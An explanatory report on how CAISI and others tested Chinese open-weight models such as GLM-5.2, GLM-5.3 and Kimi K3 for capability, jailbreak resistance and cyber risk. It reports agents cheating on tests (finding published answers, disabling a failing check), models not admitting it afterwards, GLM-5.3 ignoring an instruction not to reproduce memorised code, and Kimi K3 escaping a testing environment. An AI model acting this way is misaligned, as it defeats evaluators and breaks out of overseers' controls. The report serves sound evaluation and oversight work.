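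The other models probably didn't get this prompt. The mathematics scores for GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro match, after rounding, those that CAISI published in May, before GLM-5.2 came out. NAAIMES would allow the difference, since it requires the same scoring rules for every model but accepts different prompts when the aim is to find each model's best performance. Using different prompts is fair only if the testers look equally hard for a good one for each model. NAAIMES also advises testers to try out prompts on questions that aren't used for the reported results, because otherwise they may pick a prompt that happens to suit the test.

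As a final check, CAISI repeated two tests for which Z.ai had published scores, the graduate-level science questions in GPQA-Diamond and the AIME 2026 mathematics competition. It reports that it reproduced the results, which it takes as evidence that neither a configuration error nor the FP8 compression had significantly harmed the model's performance. It doesn't print Z.ai's figures beside its own or say how close a match it required. Both tests are question-and-answer, so the check could have missed a fault that appeared only during long agent tasks. Matching scores also can't show whether a developer trained its model on the test questions, because that would inflate the developer's and the tester's scores alike.

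### Public and private tests

Training on test questions is called contamination, and it can happen by accident when a developer collects text from the web. Private tests reduce this risk. PortBench was the only private test among the nine capability tests in the GLM-5.2 assessment. CAISI built it to measure how well a model can rewrite a command-line program in another programming language.

Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI disputed this because GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent on PortBench, a private test on which the older Opus 4.6 had scored 60. On SWE-bench Verified, a public test of repairs to real software, the gap was only about four points. The PortBench result is good evidence against Z.ai's claim, but the smaller gap on the public test is not good evidence that Z.ai trained its model on that test. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini had almost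 the same pair of scores as GLM-5.2, at 73 per cent on SWE-bench Verified and 41 on PortBench, so PortBench may just be better at separating strong models from weaker ones.

Testers can also bias a comparison by choosing tests after they have seen the results. CAISI guarded against this with DeepSeek V4 Pro by committing to its tests in advance. It considered two of them, PortBench and a "semi-private" set of abstract puzzles called ARC-AGI-2, to be uncontaminated. Without giving a reason, CAISI dropped the puzzles for GLM-5.2 and added ExploitBench, which is public. The newer assessment therefore has less protection against contamination.

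Even private questions don't stay entirely private, because CAISI has to send them to the American companies' models through an API. It can run a Chinese open-weight model on its own servers, so if any questions leaked into later training, the American models would be more likely to benefit. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the test. As a compromise, CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* suggests that testers publish the records for a representative sample of tasks and hold back the rest.

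### Safeguards on or off

CAISI ran the American models without their system-level safeguards when testing capability, because refusals can ruin such a test. SaferAI, a safety non-profit, couldn't finish a cyber benchmark on Claude Opus 4.7 because the model kept refusing, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. For the tests of safeguards and agent hijacking, CAISI switched the protections back on to match the versions the public uses. It added no filters to GLM-5.2 or the other Chinese models in either case, since a downloaded model comes without them.

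The capability comparison is a fair measure of how far Chinese developers are behind American ones, but it is misleading about what an attacker can obtain. An attacker can use all of GLM-5.2's ability but normally has to get past the filters on an American model, so the practical gap may be smaller than the measured one. CAISI also tested every model only with its trained refusals in place, so its results could understate what a modified GLM-5.2 would do on tasks that the original refuses.

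In the safeguard tests, CAISI compared complete American services, including their filters, with Chinese model weights alone. This comparison is useful to a company deciding whether to buy access to an American model or run GLM-5.2 without added protection. It can't show which developer trained its model to refuse more reliably, because the filters may account for much of the American results. To find out, CAISI would need to run the same tests on the American models with their filters off. Testing an American open-weight model would also help separate the effects of Chinese origin from those of open weights. CAISI used one, gpt-oss, as a reference model in its assessment of Kimi K2 Thinking, but included none in the safeguard tests of GLM-5.2.

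### Token budgets

In an agent task, the model chooses an action, a program carries it out, and the model reads the result before choosing again. The software that runs this loop is called a scaffold. CAISI used the same basic scaffold for most of its agent tests and gave each model a fixed budget per task. The budget was one million weighted tokens for PortBench and for CTF-Archive, a set of hacking puzzles, and half a million for SWE-bench Verified.

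CAISI calculates weighted tokens as follows:

weighted tokens = output tokens + 0.23 × unique input tokens + 0.02 × total input tokens

Total input is much larger than unique input because the model rereads the earlier conversation at every step. Suppose an agent writes 400,000 tokens and reads 600,000 unique tokens, or 20 million counting repeats. Its weighted total is 938,000 tokens (400,000 for output, 138,000 for unique input and 400,000 for total input), so it is almost out of budget.

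Giving every model the same budget stops one from winning just because it had more time. But a cheap model could do more work than an expensive one for the same money, and an attacker running the weights privately can let the model work for as long as the hardware is available. A score is therefore valid only for the budget and scaffold used in the test. CAISI says its SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of differences in budget, scaffold and instructions.

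### Models that cheat

An agent that can use the internet or run code may find a way to pass a test without doing the task. NIST's *Background*, part of a write-up CAISI published in late 2025, counts this as cheating whenever it defeats the tester's intention, even if the model broke no written rule. The write-up cites Scale AI, which caught models looking up answers online. The models' scores fell by about 15 per cent when Scale blocked access to Hugging Face, where many of the tests were stored.

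CAISI searched its own records and found two kinds of cheating. Some agents obtained the solution. In Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles from past competitions, GPT-5 succeeded three times and OpenAI's older o3 once by finding published answers on the web. Other agents passed the automated grading without doing the task as intended. GPT-4o was supposed to crash a server by exploiting a particular flaw, but instead flooded it with random data until it stopped responding. In SWE-bench Verified, o4-mini passed five of 498 tasks with code that satisfied the tests without properly fixing the fault, in one case by disabling the failing check.

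The numbers are small, but cheating slightly raised the American models' scores relative to DeepSeek's, since CAISI found no DeepSeek model that succeeded this way on Cybench or SWE-bench Verified. CAISI cautions that its search may have missed some cases. Newer models still try to cheat, and in 2026 UK AISI caught all five OpenAI and Anthropic models it tested doing so on cyber tasks, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Frontier Model Evaluations Show They Cheat* (2026) reports that the models didn't reliably admit to this when asked afterwards, so asking them is not enough.

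In response, CAISI decided to run its coding tests offline and to limit internet access in cyber tests to software installation and a list of approved sites. It also rewrote unclear rules. For example, agents may now inspect the source code of the program they are attacking, but they fail if they crash it without using the specified flaw.

CAISI also uses other AI models to search the records for violations. It found that these models work better when they are given the intended solution and when several of them assess each record independently. People then check the suspicious cases. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) sets out a procedure for such reviews, with sample code. CAISI's GLM-5.2 report describes neither the agents' internet access nor any review of the records, so readers can't tell whether CAISI applied its own remedies.

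### Testing before the weights are out

Most of this procedure depends on having the weights, which CAISI and UK AISI lacked when they first tested Kimi K3. NIST attributes the reduced set of tests to the hosting arrangements but doesn't describe them or say who ran the model. Kimi K3's overall cyber score was based only on ExploitBench, so it had a wider margin of error than the other models' scores.

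Testers in this position can't choose the model's precision or be sure there is no filter in front of it. NIST reports that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. That is a useful warning about the version NIST tested, but if the model had refused, the testers might not have known whether the refusal came from the weights or the service. The page also doesn't list the precision used for Kimi K3 or a step limit for ExploitBench, which makes the results hard to reproduce.

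Moonshot later released the weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Testers could then run the model themselves and check that the released version behaved like the one they had tested. NIST's August revision still cites the hosting limits.

### A checklist for readers

CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced draft guidance in January 2026 that is mainly for technical staff. Someone who only has a published assessment to go by can check whether the testers:

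- identified the exact model files, preferably with a hash, and said who ran them;
- gave the numerical precision and a reason for choosing it;
- listed the settings and any special prompts, and said which models received them;
- reproduced some of the developer's scores and printed both sets of figures;
- used at least one private test for each important claim, and chose the tests before seeing the results;
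- stated for each test whether every model's safeguards were on or off;
- gave all models the same budget and scaffold, or explained the differences;
- described the agents' internet access and checked the records for cheating;
- listed the tests they couldn't run and explained why.

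## Measuring general and cyber capability

The tests rarely rank the models in the same order, so CAISI combines each model's scores into one estimate of ability. It uses Item Response Theory (IRT), a method that psychologists developed for exams. IRT treats each AI model as a student and each task as an exam question, and places both on one scale.

IRT can also compare models given different tests, if the tests overlap enough. CAISI needs this because its tests have changed since 2025. Its general score for GLM-5.2 draws on results from 35 models and 15 benchmarks, although CAISI lists GLM-5.2's own results for only nine of the benchmarks.

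### From many results to one score

On CAISI's scale, the probability P that a model solves a task depends only on the distance between the model's ability and the task's difficulty:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((difficulty − ability) / 400))

If ability and difficulty are equal, the exponent is zero and P is 50 per cent. If the model's ability is 400 points above the task's difficulty, P is 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 91 per cent. If it is 400 points below, P is 1/(1 + 10), or about 9 per cent. Each additional 400 points of ability multiplies the odds of success (the chance of solving the task divided by the chance of failing) by ten. In its appendix, CAISI writes the formula with natural logarithms, and multiplying those units by about 174 converts them to points.

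Software estimates the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties together by finding the values that best fit the record of successes and failures. Suppose three tasks already have difficulties of 600, 800 and 1,000, and a new model solves two of them. Its estimated ability is about 946. A model at that level would have chances of 88, 70 and 42 per cent of solving the three tasks, which add up to two expected successes, the same number it achieved.

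A model that solves two tasks gets the same score whichever two they are. CAISI chose this version of IRT, in which tasks differ only in difficulty, because it is simple and predicts results well. But it can give the same score to two very different models. GLM-5.2's overall score doesn't show that it roughly matches the best American models in mathematics but gets only about half of Mythos Preview's score on PortBench.

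The score also depends on how much each test counts. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI gave equal weight to five domains: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI used three mathematics tests but only one abstract reasoning test, the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, so the puzzles counted as much as the three mathematics tests combined. V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 percentage points on the puzzles and by no more than three on any mathematics test, so different weights would have changed the gap between their overall scores.

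### From points to months

CAISI measures a gap in months by finding an older American model of about the same ability and comparing the release dates. GLM-5.2, released on 16 June 2026, matched GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, so it was about six months behind in general capability. In cyber it matched Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, so it was about four months behind. CAISI calculates the cyber score separately, so points on the cyber chart aren't comparable to points on the general capability chart.

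GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on the combined score but not on every test. It scored 39 per cent on CTF-Archive, where Opus 4.6 had scored 46 per cent in CAISI's May results.

CAISI also draws a straight trend line through each country's frontier models, meaning those that beat every earlier model from the same country. The lines begin with OpenAI's o1, the first frontier model trained to reason at length before answering. CAISI rejects, at the 95 per cent confidence level, any straight trend that leaves the shaded band around its country's line. The trends support a claim that the gap is widening only if no two parallel lines would fit inside the bands, one in each.

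DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 points, with a 95 per cent interval of ±28, and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 ± 28. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times as high. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 93 per cent of the time. CAISI judged V4 Pro similar to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The American frontier had risen by roughly 460 points in those eight months, or nearly 60 points a month, so an error of 28 points corresponds to about two weeks of progress. The choice of tests can shift the estimate by much more than two weeks.

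A gap in months is the age of an equally capable American model, so it depends on when the American company chose to release that model. It doesn't predict how long a foreign developer will need to catch up.

### CAISI's results from DeepSeek to GLM-5.3

CAISI's 2025 evaluation compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. The best American models were slightly ahead in general knowledge and far ahead in hacking. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the general knowledge test MMLU, DeepSeek V3.1 scored 89.0 per cent and the best American model 90.2 per cent, according to figures that CAISI republished with its Kimi K2 Thinking results. On the Cybench hacking puzzles, V3.1 solved 40 per cent and GPT-5 73.5 per cent. On CVE-Bench, which uses publicly catalogued security flaws, V3.1 solved 36.7 per cent and Opus 4 66.7 per cent. In NIST's announcement, Lutnick described DeepSeek as "trailing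 far behind", which was true of the hacking tests but not of the knowledge tests.

But DeepSeek's models were improving quickly. R1, released in January 2025, had solved only 16.7 per cent of the Cybench puzzles. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, did no better than DeepSeek's V3.1 on Cybench but reached 50.5 per cent on CVE-Bench.

V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier in May 2026, and GLM-5.2 was about six months behind in July. Part of this two-month improvement may come from a change of tests, because CAISI dropped the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles between the two evaluations, and V4 Pro had done badly on them.

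The two assessments report different kinds of margin. The ±28 points for V4 Pro is a 95 per cent interval, while the margins on GLM-5.2's individual test results are standard errors, which must be roughly doubled to give such an interval. On the GPQA-Diamond science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4 ± 2.0 per cent and Mythos Preview 92.9 ± 1.8, too close to tell which is better. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 ± 4.5 and Mythos Preview 80.1 ± 2.5, so Mythos Preview clearly did better.

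CAISI published an assessment of GLM-5.3's cyber capabilities on 17 September 2026 (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic, 2026), five weeks after the Kimi K3 page was revised. It was CAISI's sixth published assessment of a foreign model. CAISI found GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far and put it around four months behind the leading American systems (The Straits Times, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*). The cyber gap was about the same as for GLM-5.2, and American models had also improved over the summer.

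### Comparing costs

In 2025 the American model was cheaper on average across 13 benchmarks. That result reversed in 2026, when DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. Across the seven, its cost ranged from 53 per cent lower to 41 per cent higher.

CAISI chose GPT-5.4 mini by ruling out American models that performed significantly worse than V4 Pro on public tests or cost significantly more per token. No other model was left. GPT-5.4 mini's general score was 749 ± 46, so it was probably a little weaker than V4 Pro. CAISI then compared what each model spent on tasks that both had solved, using the developers' list prices:

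| Price per million tokens | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| New input | $1.74 | $0.75 |
| Input reread from a cache | $0.0145 | $0.075 |
| Output | $3.48 | $4.50 |

Which model is cheaper depends on the task. Suppose an agent writes 400,000 tokens and reads 20 million, of which 600,000 are new and the rest are earlier text it rereads. If all the reread text comes from the cache, the job costs about $2.72 with V4 Pro and $3.71 with GPT-5.4 mini. Summarising a 100,000-token document in 1,000 tokens costs about 18 cents with V4 Pro and 8 cents with GPT-5.4 mini. These estimates assume that both models use the same number of tokens, which CAISI does not assume in its measurements.

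CAISI's method leaves out money spent on failed attempts, which makes a model that often fails look cheaper than it is. It also leaves out the cost of self-hosting, where the user pays for hardware instead of tokens. The price gap with the most expensive American models may matter more to buyers. GLM-5.2 costs less than a tenth as much to run as Anthropic's Fable 5, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*.

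### Why estimates of the gap differ

UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025, it had measured a gap of six to ten months. CAISI's estimate of four months for GLM-5.2 is at the lower end of UK AISI's four-to-seven-month range, so the two institutes broadly agree. UK AISI compares open models with closed ones, whereas CAISI compares Chinese models with American ones, but this difference in method matters little for these two models.

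Estimates of general capability vary more. The research firm Artificial Analysis ranks models by their average score on many tests, and found that a Western model comparable to GLM-5.2 had come out about four months earlier. Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment studied Chinese models released before GLM-5.2. Hindustan Times reports that they were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Ihle suspects that Chinese developers "teach to the test", perhaps without meaning to.

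| Source of the estimate | Models | What the tests covered | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| CAISI, September 2026, in The Straits Times | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
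| Artificial Analysis, in Hindustan Times | GLM-5.2 | General | About 4 months |
| Ihle, in Hindustan Times | Chinese models before GLM-5.2 | General, public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| Ihle, in Hindustan Times | Chinese models before GLM-5.2 | General, private tests | 8 to 10 months |

Ihle's result explains much of the spread in the estimates. CAISI used private or semi-private tests for V4 Pro and found a gap of eight months, close to his figure for private tests. It used only one private test for GLM-5.2 and found a gap of six months.

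The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* criticised the V4 Pro assessment for showing a widening gap when Artificial Analysis showed a fairly steady one, and suggested that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda". CAISI partly answers this suspicion by having committed to its tests in advance, so it could not have picked them because DeepSeek had failed them. But the tests could still have happened to suit American models, which an advance commitment would not reveal.

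The difference in scales may also explain some of the disagreement. An average of test scores counts a rise from 50 to 55 per cent the same as one from 90 to 95 per cent. On CAISI's scale, the first adds about 35 points and the second about 130, because the odds of success rise much more. As the best models approach full marks, their lead can therefore grow in points while staying the same in percentages. Neither scale is wrong, so comparing a chart in points with one in percentages can't settle whether the gap is widening.

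The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee attribute much of China's apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models. If they are right, the size of the gap between American and Chinese models depends on both Chinese research and how quickly Chinese developers can gain access to each new American model.

### ExploitBench and CTF-Archive

The 41 tasks in ExploitBench use flaws found since 2023 in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. For each task, the model gets a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that fixes it. The model then tries to build the most powerful exploit it can, without having to discover the flaw itself.

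The scoring follows the stages of such an attack. A model first reaches the faulty code and makes the program crash. It may then read and write memory that should be off limits, control the order in which the program runs its instructions, and finally run code of its own choosing. The last stage, arbitrary code execution, gives an attacker control of the program. ExploitBench divides the stages into 16 flags, and CAISI reports the percentage of available flags that a model captured. A model can therefore score quite well without completing a single attack.

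CTF-Archive covers a wider range of hacking skills. CAISI built it from 285 difficult "capture the flag" problems, in which a player has to break into a program or decode some data to find a hidden piece of text. Each problem is either solved or not. CAISI published these results, with standard errors:

| Model | ExploitBench (%) | CTF-Archive (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4 ± 0.9 | 39.3 ± 2.9 |
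| DeepSeek V4 Pro | No result | 32, estimated from part of the test |
| Opus 4.8 | 38.1 ± 1.1 | 48.4 ± 3.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7 ± 1.1 | 70.5 ± 2.7 |
| Mythos Preview | 57.2 ± 1.1 | 65.6 ± 2.8 |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 are close on ExploitBench but 22 points apart on CTF-Archive, so neither test alone can measure overall cyber ability. CAISI also used IRT to produce the figure for V4 Pro. It ran only some of the problems and predicted the results on the rest from the model's estimated ability and the problems' estimated difficulties.

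### Two scores for GLM-5.2

GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 per cent on ExploitBench in the assessment of that model and 24 per cent in the assessment of Kimi K3. The difference could be due to chance. The first score has a standard error of 0.9, which gives a 95 per cent interval of about 19.6 to 23.2, just below the second score. If the second score has a similar margin of error, chance would produce a difference this large roughly one time in 20.

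It is at least as likely that the test was run differently. For the GLM-5.2 report, CAISI rebuilt ExploitBench in its own testing software and switched on an option called AutoNudge, which the Kimi K3 page doesn't mention. CAISI assessed Kimi K3 jointly with UK AISI, which may have used other settings.

The scoring could differ as well. Z.ai's own figure for GLM-5.2 is 24.4 per cent, according to My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*. The developer's model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026), says that Z.ai counts every flag the model captured in any of three "revisions", apparently repeated runs. A model that captures three flags in one run and four in another, with two flags in common, has an average of 3.5 but a combined total of five. If the Kimi K3 assessment also combined runs in this way, which nothing published confirms, its score for GLM-5.2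 would be higher.

Until NIST explains the difference between the 24 and 21.4 per cent figures, Kimi K3's score should be compared only with the 24 per cent, which appears on the same page. Using 21.4 would add almost three points to Kimi K3's lead.

### Kimi K3 and the simulated company network

Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, eight points more than GLM-5.2. Its score came from the stages before arbitrary code execution, which it didn't achieve in any of the 41 tasks. The most capable models achieved it in 20 on average, according to NIST. A model with a true success rate of up to about 7 per cent could plausibly fail all 41 tasks, so the result doesn't prove that Kimi K3 can never succeed.

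CAISI and UK AISI also tested Kimi K3 on The Last Ones, a cyber range that simulates a company network with about 20 computers in four sections. The model starts with a foothold inside the network and has to complete a chain of 32 steps.

With a limit of 100 million tokens per run, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and GLM-5.2 reached step 11, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs, so the other nine must have stopped at around step 15 on average. Four publicly released closed models had already done so, and the best two succeeded in six and seven runs out of ten.

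One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. But an attacker who can try again needs less reliability. If the true rate is 10 per cent and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is about 65 per cent.

Repeated attempts would be riskier against a real company. The Last Ones has no active defenders or defensive software, and models aren't penalized for setting off alarms. Its designers also built in a path to the goal, which a real network may not have. NIST concludes that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if someone directs it and gives it initial access. That conclusion is reasonable given one success, but the test didn't measure how the model would perform against a security team that detects it partway through an attack.

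Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Kimi K3 also broke out of a UK AISI testing environment, although it didn't try to breach other companies' websites. They don't say whether this happened during the joint assessment. An ExploitBench score wouldn't record such an escape, so assessors need to report it separately.

### GLM-5.3 and the outside tests

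GLM-5.3 appeared less than two months after GLM-5.2 and uses the same underlying model. Z.ai improved it through more training on a larger and more varied set of tasks. The company reports that the model's ExploitBench score rose from 24.4 to 54.4 per cent. On CyberGym, another cyber test, the score rose only from 77.2 to 84.5 per cent, so an assessor who relied on that test would have considered the update minor. On a third test, ExploitGym, GLM-5.3 completed 105 tasks within a two-hour limit, compared with 29 for GLM-5.2.

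Japan's AI Safety Institute supports the claim of a large jump. On 30 October it reported that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as GLM-5.2 at developing exploits, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 in *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, whose release it had restricted because of the model's hacking ability. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench and Mythos Preview in 56 of 410. These rates, 12 and 14 per cent, each have a margin of error of about three percentage points even if every attempt is treated as independent, so this test can't distinguish the two models. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview about four months before GLM-5.3 came out, which fits CAISI's estimate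 of the gap.

Anthropic also tested the models on its own set of tasks, Binary Exploitation. GLM-5.3 took full control of the program's flow in 4 per cent of 100 randomly chosen tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 never did. In another trial, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash received public information about two known flaws, one of them in Chrome, and combined the flaws into a working exploit. This took eight hours of computing and 20 minutes of a person's attention, and cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. Anthropic sells competing models and has a commercial interest in making open ones look dangerous. But its results agree on the size of the improvement with those of the Japanese institute and of Z.ai, which has the opposite interest.

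The security firm Irregular found a larger gap when it tested whole operations. GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once. That was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model, but leading closed models had completed nine of ten and 12 of 12 in separate evaluations, according to Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests*. The scenarios weren't identical, so the fractions can't rank the models exactly. They also don't show how often GLM-5.3 failed the three scenarios it completed.

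These results are compatible with Anthropic's. Building an exploit is one difficult task, whereas running an operation requires a model to move between machines, repair its tools and remember what it has learned. GLM-5.3 may have caught up with Mythos Preview at building exploits without being close to the best models at running operations. CAISI's single cyber score would hide such differences by averaging them.

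Irregular also questioned what some successes measure. In tests of finding flaws in open-source software, code that GLM-5.3 had reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80 per cent of the successful runs the firm examined. The rules allowed this. In a separate evaluation, Irregular told the model not to reproduce code from memory, but it repeatedly did so, as *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) also reports. Remembered code can help an attacker whose target runs well-known software, but it would help much less against a company's private code, so a high score on public software may overstate the danger to private code.

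### Absolute capability or distance from the frontier

Much of this evidence fits Remler's argument that the department should judge a model by what it can do, not by how far it is behind the best American models. A small company whose network Kimi K3 could take over is no safer just because American models complete the same attack more often. CrowdStrike researchers reported that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries, according to Ding and Anderson. DeepSeek's models have been well behind the best American ones in every CAISI assessment, but the attackers evidently found one good enough to use.

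Although the gap in months doesn't measure danger, it is useful for planning repairs, because defenders can use it as a head start. Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. About four months later, GLM-5.3 gave everyone a model of similar ability on at least one test, which exposed any vulnerabilities the defenders hadn't yet repaired. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that UK AISI warned that the shrinking gap leaves less time to prepare.

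An absolute measure also needs a comparison with what attackers already have. In CAISI's 2025 tests, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss solved 49.5 per cent of the Cybench puzzles and 42.2 per cent of the CVE-Bench tasks, more than DeepSeek V3.1 on both. V3.1 was a capable hacking tool, but on these tests it gave attackers little that they couldn't get from gpt-oss. GLM-5.3 is different because, by CAISI's account, it was more capable in cyber than any earlier open-weight model. The useful comparison for misuse is thus with the best model that anyone can already download, but CAISI's headline comparison is with closed American models.

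CAISI's points can't serve as the absolute measure, because a score of 800 means only that a model has an even chance of completing tasks of difficulty 800, and nobody has established how many points an intruder needs. The department would have to name the tasks that matter and set the threshold before testing, because those choices can decide whether a model passes. Kimi K3 passes if the threshold is one unaided takeover of a weakly defended network, but fails if it is arbitrary code execution in a browser engine, which the model failed to achieve 41 times out of 41.

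Thresholds would also prevent a misreading of newer releases. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it, that Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro, and that Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship Qwen model. CAISI may soon measure a wider cyber gap between new Chinese models and the American frontier, but attackers will still have GLM-5.3. So when assessing misuse, the department should track the most capable model ever released with open weights.

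## Testing safeguards and resistance to agent hijacking

Capability scores measure what a model can do when unrestrained. CAISI separately tests whether a model will help a user who intends harm, and whether an outsider can turn the model against its own user. A model can do well on one of these tests and badly on the other. Refusing harmful requests protects third parties, but an attacker who has downloaded the weights can remove that safeguard. Resistance to hijacking protects the user, who therefore has good reason to keep it. A company that wants to self-host a Chinese model should look at the hijacking results before the refusal results.

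### Openly malicious requests

For its refusal test, CAISI wrote 30 requests for help with hacking, each answerable in a single reply. They cover planning attacks, writing attack code, sabotage and getting past common defences. Many hacking questions have harmless uses, because companies attack their own networks to find weaknesses. CAISI therefore gave each request a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose, so that the right response is always to refuse.

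CAISI gives each model the requests unmodified, then again with a jailbreak. Some jailbreaks work only on certain models, so CAISI tries 30 publicly known ones and reports the most effective for each model. This is more realistic than using one jailbreak on every model, because an attacker would also try several.

Other AI models then grade each answer on whether it fully complies with the request and on what share of the keywords expected in a useful answer it contains. The keyword score is needed because a model may agree to help but give only vague advice. The score is a rough measure, since an answer can contain all the right terms and still include code that doesn't work.

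A model that refused every question about computer security would get a perfect score on this test but would be useless to a company's security team. A refusal test should therefore also include harmless questions on the same subjects and measure how many the model refuses.

DeepSeek's models resisted jailbreaking very poorly in 2025 tests. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528, the most secure of the three NIST reported on, answered 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, while the American reference models answered 8 per cent. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study* gives similar ranges (95 to 100 per cent for DeepSeek, 5 to 12 for the American models) and adds that DeepSeek's answers on phishing and malware were detailed. According to Fortune (2025), researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania had already tried 50 common jailbreak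 prompts on the original R1, which blocked none of them. The two groups tested separately, so the weakness is unlikely to come from one tester's choice of prompts. NIST's announcement gives no separate figure for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. Such a figure would help show how much of the gap was due to filters on the closed models.

Less than a year later, GLM-5.2 did much better. It refused most of the 30 requests even with the jailbreak that worked best on it, which also tended to make its answers less detailed. This may be because a prompt that disguises a request well enough to get past a refusal also confuses the model about what the user wants. The result doesn't show that Chinese models in general have improved. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 alongside GLM-5.2 and judged GLM-5.2 potentially more robust than either.

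### Exploits without refusals

GLM-5.2 never refused when CAISI asked it to build exploits in ten tasks from ExploitBench, which also serves as a capability test. The testers counted the messages each model completed before it refused or a filter blocked it, and stopped at 300 messages.

The wording of the tasks probably explains most of the difference. An ExploitBench task doesn't mention a victim or a crime, and a defender might set the same task to find out how urgently a flaw needs repair. The work is also split into many small steps, such as compiling a program or reading an error message, few of which look malicious on their own. The tasks therefore contain little that would trigger a refusal in a model that has learned to refuse requests that state bad intentions.

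Real attackers don't have to state their intentions, so the 30 requests are the easy case. A good score on them mainly means that the model will refuse requests from careless or inexperienced users. The exploit tasks are closer to how a skilled attacker would use the model, but a model that refused them would also be less useful to defenders. A company that controls access to its model can give selected defenders a less restricted version, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Z.ai publishes one set of weights for everyone, so it has to choose between making the model less useful to defenders and making attacks easier.

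Ten tasks are a small sample. A model that refused a quarter of such tasks would refuse none of ten about one time in 18. But newer models behave the same way. NIST reported in July 2026 that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploits or attacks on a network. GLM-5.3 refused none of the 13 attack scenarios that the security firm Irregular gave it. Irregular tested the officially released version, as Pogorelec notes, so any changes Z.ai made during its two-week delay didn't make the model refuse these attacks.

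GLM-5.3's refusals of openly harmful requests also look weak. *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ*, from the Japanese news site ITmedia, reports that Anthropic found the model took part in harmful work in 64 per cent of cases under one simple technique and 92 per cent under another, while Claude with its safeguards on did none. The conditions differed between the tests, so neither figure is a general failure rate, and Anthropic competes with GLM-5.3's developer. The findings don't contradict CAISI's result on GLM-5.2, because the model and the tests were different.

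Whether a model refuses harmful requests matters only if it is able to carry them out. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 both complied with requests to build exploits, but GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high on ExploitBench, according to Z.ai's own figures. An assessment that reported only refusals would have shown no difference between them.

### Sensitive biology questions

CAISI also asks models a private set of sensitive biology questions, with and without jailbreaks, and grades the answers for compliance and detail. GLM-5.2 answered a smaller share of the questions than the other Chinese models tested but a much larger share than the American models, and its answers were more detailed than the American models' answers. Filters on the American models may explain part of the difference. Jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed here too.

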